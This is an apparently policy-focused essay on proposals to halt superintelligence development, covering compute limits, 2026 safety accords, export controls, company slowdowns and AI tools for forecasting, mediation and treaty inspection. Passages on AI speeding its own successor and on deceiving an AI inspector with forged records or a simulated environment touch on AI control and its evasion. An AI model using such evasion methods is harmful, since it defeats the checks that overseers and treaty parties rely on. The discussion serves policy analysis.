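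Research is much harder to inspect than hardware, because a new training method may begin as a few pages of mathematics, which inspectors cannot count. MIRI thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. But the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme of that size for years. AI researchers are harder to hide in one respect, because many are well known and have worked with foreign colleagues.

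### Cheaper training

MIRI wants to restrict research because better methods would gradually make the limits on computing power useless. It cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and eventually people could train dangerous models on ordinary computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven when it appeared.

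Recent evidence suggests that strong models already need less computing power than outsiders thought. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ can miss quite capable models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵ instead.

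This matters less for MIRI's ban than for existing laws, because MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶. But it makes cheating easier, since a secret project would need fewer chips to match the leading companies.

This is a bigger problem for plans that would let AI research continue in the open. The best known is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Under this "Plan A", companies publish all their AI research, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and countries deliberately leave their computing power where the others could destroy it. The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, points out that publishing every advance is safe only if nobody outside the monitored data centres has enough computing power to use it. If leading models need fewer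 than 10²⁶ operations, people outside those centres may have enough quite soon.

Another participant thought the news was less damaging. Anthropic's statement covers most but not all of its 2026 models, and the strongest ones may have used more. Nobody knows how many operations a dangerous model needs, which is the important figure. A third participant concluded that a deal like Plan A could still work but would not last as long.

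Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for companies to limit "pretraining loss" instead of computing power. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss means better predictions. Each company would promise not to go below an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This limit would account for better training methods, because the loss reflects how well a model predicts text however it was trained. But the measure doesn't cover the second stage, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A foreign government would also find it harder to check than a count of chips.

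Another weakness of MIRI's agreement has grown since 2025. The agreement lets people keep running the models they already have, which MIRI says is safe only if the halt begins before AI can do a large part of AI research. After that, inspectors would also have to control how people use existing models, which would be far more intrusive. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor without human involvement but might be able to soon.

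### Why a government might keep the agreement

Whether governments would want to cheat depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Suppose two rival governments each assign a value of 80 to a halt that both observe, 100 to having superintelligence themselves, and 30 to the rival having it. If a launch goes wrong, both get 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

If the rival keeps to the halt, a government that cheats can expect a payoff of 100 multiplied by the chance that its launch succeeds. This is more than the 80 it would get by halting only if the risk of catastrophe is below 20 percent. Above that, each government prefers to halt as long as the other does, so they face a coordination problem instead of a prisoners' dilemma. But if the rival is racing, halting alone is the worse choice unless disaster is certain, because the rival will launch anyway.

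Each government therefore has to judge how likely the other is to be cheating in secret. The table shows how suspicious the governments can be in this example before the halt breaks down.

| Risk of catastrophe from a launch | Highest chance of secret cheating at which a government still prefers to halt |
|---|---|
| 10% | None; it would cheat even if sure that its rival was not |
| 25% | 16% |
| 50% | 63% |
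| 75% | 86% |

Governments that are very afraid of superintelligence could keep an agreement with fairly poor inspections, while those that are only somewhat afraid would need excellent ones. The exact figures depend on the invented values. For example, a government that cared less about winning, and valued a shared halt at 95, would keep to it at a 10 percent risk if it trusted its rival. MIRI argues that a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to persuade any government. That is a reasonable view of what humanity should do, but a government that expects to rule the world if it wins may disagree.

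The example also leaves out punishment. If inspectors could detect a secret project months before it succeeded, the other side could start racing too, and the cheater would gain much less.

### Promises by December 2026

In early December 2026, no international agreement stopped anyone from building a superintelligence. Governments and companies had made several AI safety promises, mostly about inspection and disclosure.

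On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

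The accord now has deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that the six companies met the administration's AI task force in December and agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that they set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Auditors could check whether a company follows its own safety rules. They could not stop it from building a more capable model, but a halt would need people with their skills and access.

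Other governments have made broader but looser commitments. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

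Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". Like the UN framework, the compact is still a proposal. The prime minister's office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

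The most useful step towards a halt may be a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House took steps to set up with China during a Chinese state visit in September. Such a hotline would not limit AI itself. The Cold War hotline did not limit any weapons either, but it was set up in the same year as the first treaty on nuclear tests.

### Laws, bills and chip exports

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that its definitions would cover AI that people already use. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. An American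 ban alone would bind the leading companies, but MIRI estimates that a Chinese company would catch up with them after about six months.

The clearest binding rules cover chip exports. Since 19 November, American exporters have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule closes a gap that let Chinese companies use such chips abroad without importing them. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the Chinese company Moonshot expects that losing this access entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more.

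Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three proposals that Amodei supports: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. The original 2025 version of the Chip Security bill would have required exported chips to include a way to confirm their location, which inspectors under a future treaty could also use.

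Export controls slow one competitor but leave the other free to continue, so they do not halt development. They could help bring about a halt if the United States offered to relax them in return for inspections. They could also convince China that talk of safety is an excuse to keep it behind, and encourage it to build its own chip industry, whose output foreign inspectors could not count.

### Companies that slow down, and the law that may stop them

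Some companies have said they want to go more slowly. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that safety work needed time to catch up with AI's abilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with proposals for legislation, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve future models. Amodei's company, Anthropic, will itself wait 14 days as an experiment. It has also postponed a large training run, a delay also reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

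The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time such measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the figures for waiting periods and the postponed run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies publish audited accounts of how they use their computing power and devote at most 15 percent of it to making AI more capable.

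| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones one training run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| A 14-day wait for every new leading model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every new leading model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| A 15 percent cap from January 2027 | Very rapid self-improvement by AI | About 1 year |

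These are rough results from one group's models, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. Even the longest delay is far shorter than the decades MIRI wants. Larsen and Dean say governments should use the year to negotiate something more lasting. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the driver to stop and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85.

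Companies that want to slow down together also face competition law. Courts may treat an agreement between rivals to delay their products as an illegal restriction of supply, even if their motives are good. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement. The Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

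Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what companies may do. An exemption could let the largest companies agree on limits that mainly hurt smaller rivals. Antitrust law is much more of an obstacle to private deals than to a treaty or a law, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. This is a reason for governments to set the limits themselves.

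### The case that a halt is impossible, and the reply

Amodei opposes a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are very large, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He instead wants outside evaluators at every leading company, rules that let democratic governments and industry control the pace, and cooperation with China on safety while export controls stay in place. He thinks careful choices could make the risks very small.

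Advocates of a halt disagree most about how long safety will take. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, while the American lead over China is much shorter. If so, the United States cannot make itself safe by slowing down on its own and needs an agreement with China, whether or not one looks feasible. If Amodei is right that a modest slowdown is enough, safety depends much less on China. Neither side can settle this with evidence yet, because nobody knows how fast alignment research will progress.

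The argument about authoritarian states is strong against a halt by democracies alone but much weaker against one that includes China, because no authoritarian state would build a superintelligence first as long as inspections worked. Critics also fear that the agreement itself would lead to authoritarian rule, since governments would track chips and watch researchers. MIRI accepts that this could happen but thinks the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the first superintelligence.

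MIRI's case that a halt is feasible relies on leaders changing their minds. MIRI expects them to act once they understand the danger, and it thinks the United States and China together could persuade or pressure nearly every other country. It points to a late 2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 Associated Press–NORC poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly. However, many people dislike AI because of its effects on jobs or electricity use, and they may not support decades of inspections and limits on research.

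The two sides also differ on what to do before an agreement exists. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race, and try to slow China down. This fallback makes a pause less risky, but it also requires the United States to keep its chips and researchers ready, which China could see as preparation to cheat.

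MIRI accepts a similar danger by proposing to let countries keep their chips, since a government that left the agreement could quickly start training again. If members dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving the others much longer to stop it. But people would lose most of the AI they already use, and MIRI doubts that governments would accept that.

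## Can weaker AI help people act together?

Even if governments halted work on superintelligence, people would keep the AI they already have, and it might help their institutions reduce existential risk. One reader of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that people could get very ambitious benefits from AI without making it autonomous or good at everything, and that "each boost to our wisdom marginally reduces the risks of badly-judged gambles". The reader objected that the paper seems to offer only a choice between building a superintelligence that can solve almost any problem and having no hope of becoming wiser and better coordinated, which the reader called "a terribly false dichotomy". This criticism fits Bostrom's simplest calculation, which compares launching now with never launching, better than his later ones, in which people can wait while medicine improves.

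Sourbut's *AI for Human Reasoning for Rationalists* also argues for a "middle ground", in which people can use existing AI to correct weaknesses in their thinking one at a time, without waiting for brain implants or genetic engineering.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes the fullest case that weaker AI can help. Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, wants people to speed up the development of tools that help them foresee dangers, reach agreements and deal with particular risks, for example by automating AI safety research. It expects most of these tools to be built eventually, so a deliberate effort might bring one forward by only weeks or months, or perhaps by years if companies see little profit in it. But AI is changing so fast that a few months could determine whether a defence is ready before the danger it is meant to counter. Developers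 can also build such tools without anyone else's consent, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires an agreement.

### Forecasting

People who see a danger coming have more time to agree on a response. An AI forecaster that rival governments trusted could also give them the same expectations about the danger. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups that knew the threshold for disaster contributed about twice as much to preventing it as groups that did not.

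AI forecasting improved very quickly in 2026. The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or "bots". Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
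| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The choice of bots also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the professionals.

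Other comparisons give similar results. In September AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew an earlier judgement that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, though de Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and must extrapolate from them.

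Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market price with them. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that no forecaster, human or machine, had reliably beaten that price. A system could therefore score well on those questions mostly by copying the price, which people had already worked out.

Governments that want to prevent a catastrophe need to know what would happen if they took a particular action, such as signing a treaty. The Metaculus questions for spring 2026 covered more ordinary events, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts think the systems have improved but are still behind the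 best humans.

Even a correct answer to an "if" question can mislead about cause and effect. If countries that sign a safety treaty have fewer accidents, the reason may be that careful countries are more likely to sign. To test whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and replay the game from there many times.

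AI progress has been unusually hard to predict. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one in September. For now, AI forecasts are most useful for questions about the next few months, such as whether an outbreak will spread or a ceasefire will hold. They are least reliable about how fast AI will advance, which people most need to know to decide when to halt its development.

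### Finding common ground

Consulting the public can be very slow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give the example of the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, which patients and doctors improved through a consultation that took 20 years. Google DeepMind built the "Habermas Machine" to speed up such discussions. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who debate under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works as follows:

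1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election to choose the best ones.
4. The participants rank these and write criticisms of the winner. The system then revises it, and they vote again.

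*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the system on 5,734 people in Britain. In one experiment, 75 groups compared its statements with those of a human mediator and preferred the system's 56 percent of the time. The mediators were randomly chosen participants who had some training and could earn a bonus, not professionals, so the result does not show that the system would beat an experienced diplomat.

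In the main experiments, the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question widened by about eight percentage points as people moved towards agreement. One person changing sides in a group of five, turning a 3–2 split into 4–1, widens the gap by 40 points, so the average effect was like one such change in every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent in the first set of experiments. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer together.

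The machine's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29 percent of a group on average, and their views had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones. Opinions also seemed to converge when a human mediator wrote the better statement, so mediation itself may explain much of the convergence. The machine's main advantage is speed, since it takes seconds instead of the several minutes a person needs.

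The researchers then held an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. After discussion, support rose from 60 to 75 percent for reducing the prison population and from 39 to 51 percent for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter. Views on Brexit did not change, which is discouraging for disputes between nuclear powers, since these are usually at least as entrenched.

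Many people may not want a machine to run their discussions. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI ran it, though they did not see any of its work. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) collects objections from scholars who think that approval is a poor measure of a good debate, and that people must be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. The voting rule that designers choose could also give minorities more or less influence.

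The Habermas Machine has worked only with groups of about five, although newer models could read a thousand opinions at once. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that people's attention is now the limit, since they still have to read, write and come back to the discussion. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This would save time, but people who did not take part in a debate would have less reason to change their minds or accept the result.

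### Bargaining between rivals

Citizens in these experiments gained little by hiding what they wanted, but governments often gain a great deal from doing so. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a possible system in which each side tells its own AI delegate what it really wants. A neutral AI mediator would receive this information in confidence, search for deals both sides would like, and propose them without revealing anything else it was told. Forethought says nobody can yet make such a system secure enough for high-stakes talks.

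Better AI would not remove the incentive to lie to the mediator. A commenter on *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* raises the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal if both sides have private information, can walk away and receive no outside subsidy. Suppose a buyer and a seller each value an item at a random amount between 0 and 100. A deal would benefit both whenever the buyer's value is higher, but even the best possible procedure produces one only when it is higher by at least 25. That procedure misses about 44 percent of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable, so it loses only about 16 percent of the total gain.

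The theorem therefore leaves AI plenty of room to improve on human negotiators, who also miss deals because they run out of time or never think of them. Governments that deal with each other repeatedly may bargain more honestly to protect their reputations. They can also negotiate several issues at once, which may reduce the loss further.

### Checking who keeps a treaty

The United States rejected inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, partly on the grounds that inspectors might expose drug companies' secrets. An AI inspector could in principle meet that objection. In Forethought's design, two parties agree on the questions the inspector must answer. It examines all of one party's records, requests any that seem to be missing, and reports its conclusions and how reliable it rates the evidence. The operators then delete the records, so the other party never sees them.

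Even an imperfect inspector could help preserve a halt on superintelligence. In the earlier example, two rival governments each see a 25 percent risk of catastrophe from a launch and prefer to halt only if they think the chance of secret cheating is below 16 percent. Suppose one of them initially puts that chance at 30 percent. If an inspection that would catch 70 percent of secret projects finds nothing, the government's estimate should fall to about 11 percent, low enough for it to keep the agreement.

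But the United States also objected in 2001 that inspections would miss determined cheats, and AI may not solve that problem. A government could give an AI inspector forged records or run it in a simulated environment. One suggested remedy is to give the inspector cameras, internet access and eventually robots, so it can look for inconsistencies itself. Both governments would also need proof of exactly which program was running on the inspector's computer.

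Forethought ranks six coordination tools roughly by feasibility and puts confidential inspection last, calling it "technologically difficult". It suggests starting with financial and legal audits, where a mistake would do less harm. Companies already have reasons to pay for forecasting and mediation, but a treaty inspector would mostly benefit the public, so governments and charities would do more good by funding the inspector instead.

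### Earlier warning of outbreaks

Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, health officials who discover an outbreak two weeks earlier face about one-eleventh as many cases. Forethought suggests AI could look for signs of new pathogens, screen orders for dangerous DNA, and advise people about their own exposure to a disease.

Automated warnings have a mixed record. On 31 December 2019 the Canadian company BlueDot, whose software scans news reports for signs of disease, warned its clients about an unusual pneumonia in Wuhan. ProMED, a service edited by human experts, had published a report late the previous day. Governments then took weeks to respond, so a slightly faster alarm would have made little difference. At one point in the 2012–13 flu season, Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from internet searches, predicted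 about twice as many doctor visits as officials recorded.

Newer systems may be much better at detecting outbreaks, especially if they can analyze genetic material in wastewater instead of relying on news and searches. They would still depend on governments to share samples and respond to warnings. Faster software would not settle the long dispute over the Pandemic Agreement, which is about sharing those samples.

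### Help for attackers

AI that helps people protect themselves can also help others attack them. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that cyberattacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Many attackers used cheap open models, which no company can withdraw. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received reports of 830 breaches in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and that AI probably played a part in many of them.

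These attacks show that AI well short of superintelligence is already adding to the dangers people face, but not that it has added much to existential risk. The British agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. A more serious worry is that attackers could use AI to help them steal an advanced AI model, disable a warning system or engineer a disease. Defenders can use AI too, but they have to protect every system, while an attacker only has to find one that somebody neglected.

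Tools for cooperation have a similar problem, because people can also cooperate to do harm. Forethought warns that tools for confidential negotiation could help companies fix prices or help a small group plan a coup. Tools that make threats or promises impossible to back out of could encourage extortion. Forethought expects the benefits to be larger if developers choose carefully what to build, but says this is still an open question. Businesses will probably adopt such tools before diplomats do, so the tools could help cartels before they help countries negotiate treaties.

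### What better advice can change

Better advice can change what a government does if the government is mistaken about the facts. In the example of the two rivals, a government that thinks launching a superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk would cheat even if it were sure that the other side was not cheating. If a trusted forecast persuaded it that the risk was 25 percent, it would keep the agreement as long as it trusted its rival enough, even though its goals had not changed.

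But advice does much less when governments want incompatible things. The United States and Russia let New START expire although both understood the danger of nuclear war. Information may not settle factual disputes either, since specialists and superforecasters still disagreed about the risk of extinction after the 2022 tournament. So the objection that better advice does not change what states want is largely right. It is a reason to expect more from AI inspectors than from AI advisers, because inspectors can make cooperation safer for governments that remain selfish.

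### Depending on systems that people cannot check

People who rely on accurate tools may lose the ability to notice when the tools are wrong. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28 percent of patients before the centres introduced AI, but in only 22 percent afterwards. Other changes at the centres might explain some of the fall, but the study still supports this objection.

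Diplomats and intelligence analysts might lose their skills in the same way, and their mistakes would be harder to discover than a missed growth. People can check an AI forecaster's record, but an AI that advises on a nuclear crisis may never face the same situation twice. Governments could reduce the danger by having people make their own judgements before seeing the AI's.

Different tools might also fail together. If many negotiation systems used the same underlying model, they would all share its blind spots and its biases towards one side, according to the discussion of Forethought's sketches. Rival governments could use separately developed models, though companies train these on much of the same text.

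### Many tools or one superintelligence?

The reader who complained of a false dichotomy also conceded that a large network of people and AI tools might count as a kind of superintelligence. It would meet the usual definition if it outperformed the best humans in practically every field. But it could still be much safer than a single agent if people made the decisions linking one tool to the next and could remove a faulty tool without losing the others.

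Many of the proposals would gradually take those decisions away from people. AI delegates would negotiate an agreement, an AI inspector would monitor it, and an AI judge would settle disputes. People could still appeal, but after some years they might no longer understand the agreements well enough to know when to appeal.

The tools are also closely tied to the technology that might become a superintelligence. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. Much of the tools' improvement therefore probably comes from the same progress that supporters of a halt want to stop. *Coercive Cooperation* argues that rivals could use very advanced AI to build strictly limited defensive weapons and verify each other's. That may be a good use for such AI, but people would first have to develop the AI safely.

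People could keep using today's forecasting and mediation tools under the halt that MIRI proposes, but the halt might prevent confidential treaty inspection by AI. If an AI inspector would have to be much more capable than today's AI, nobody could build one without doing the research that the halt forbids.
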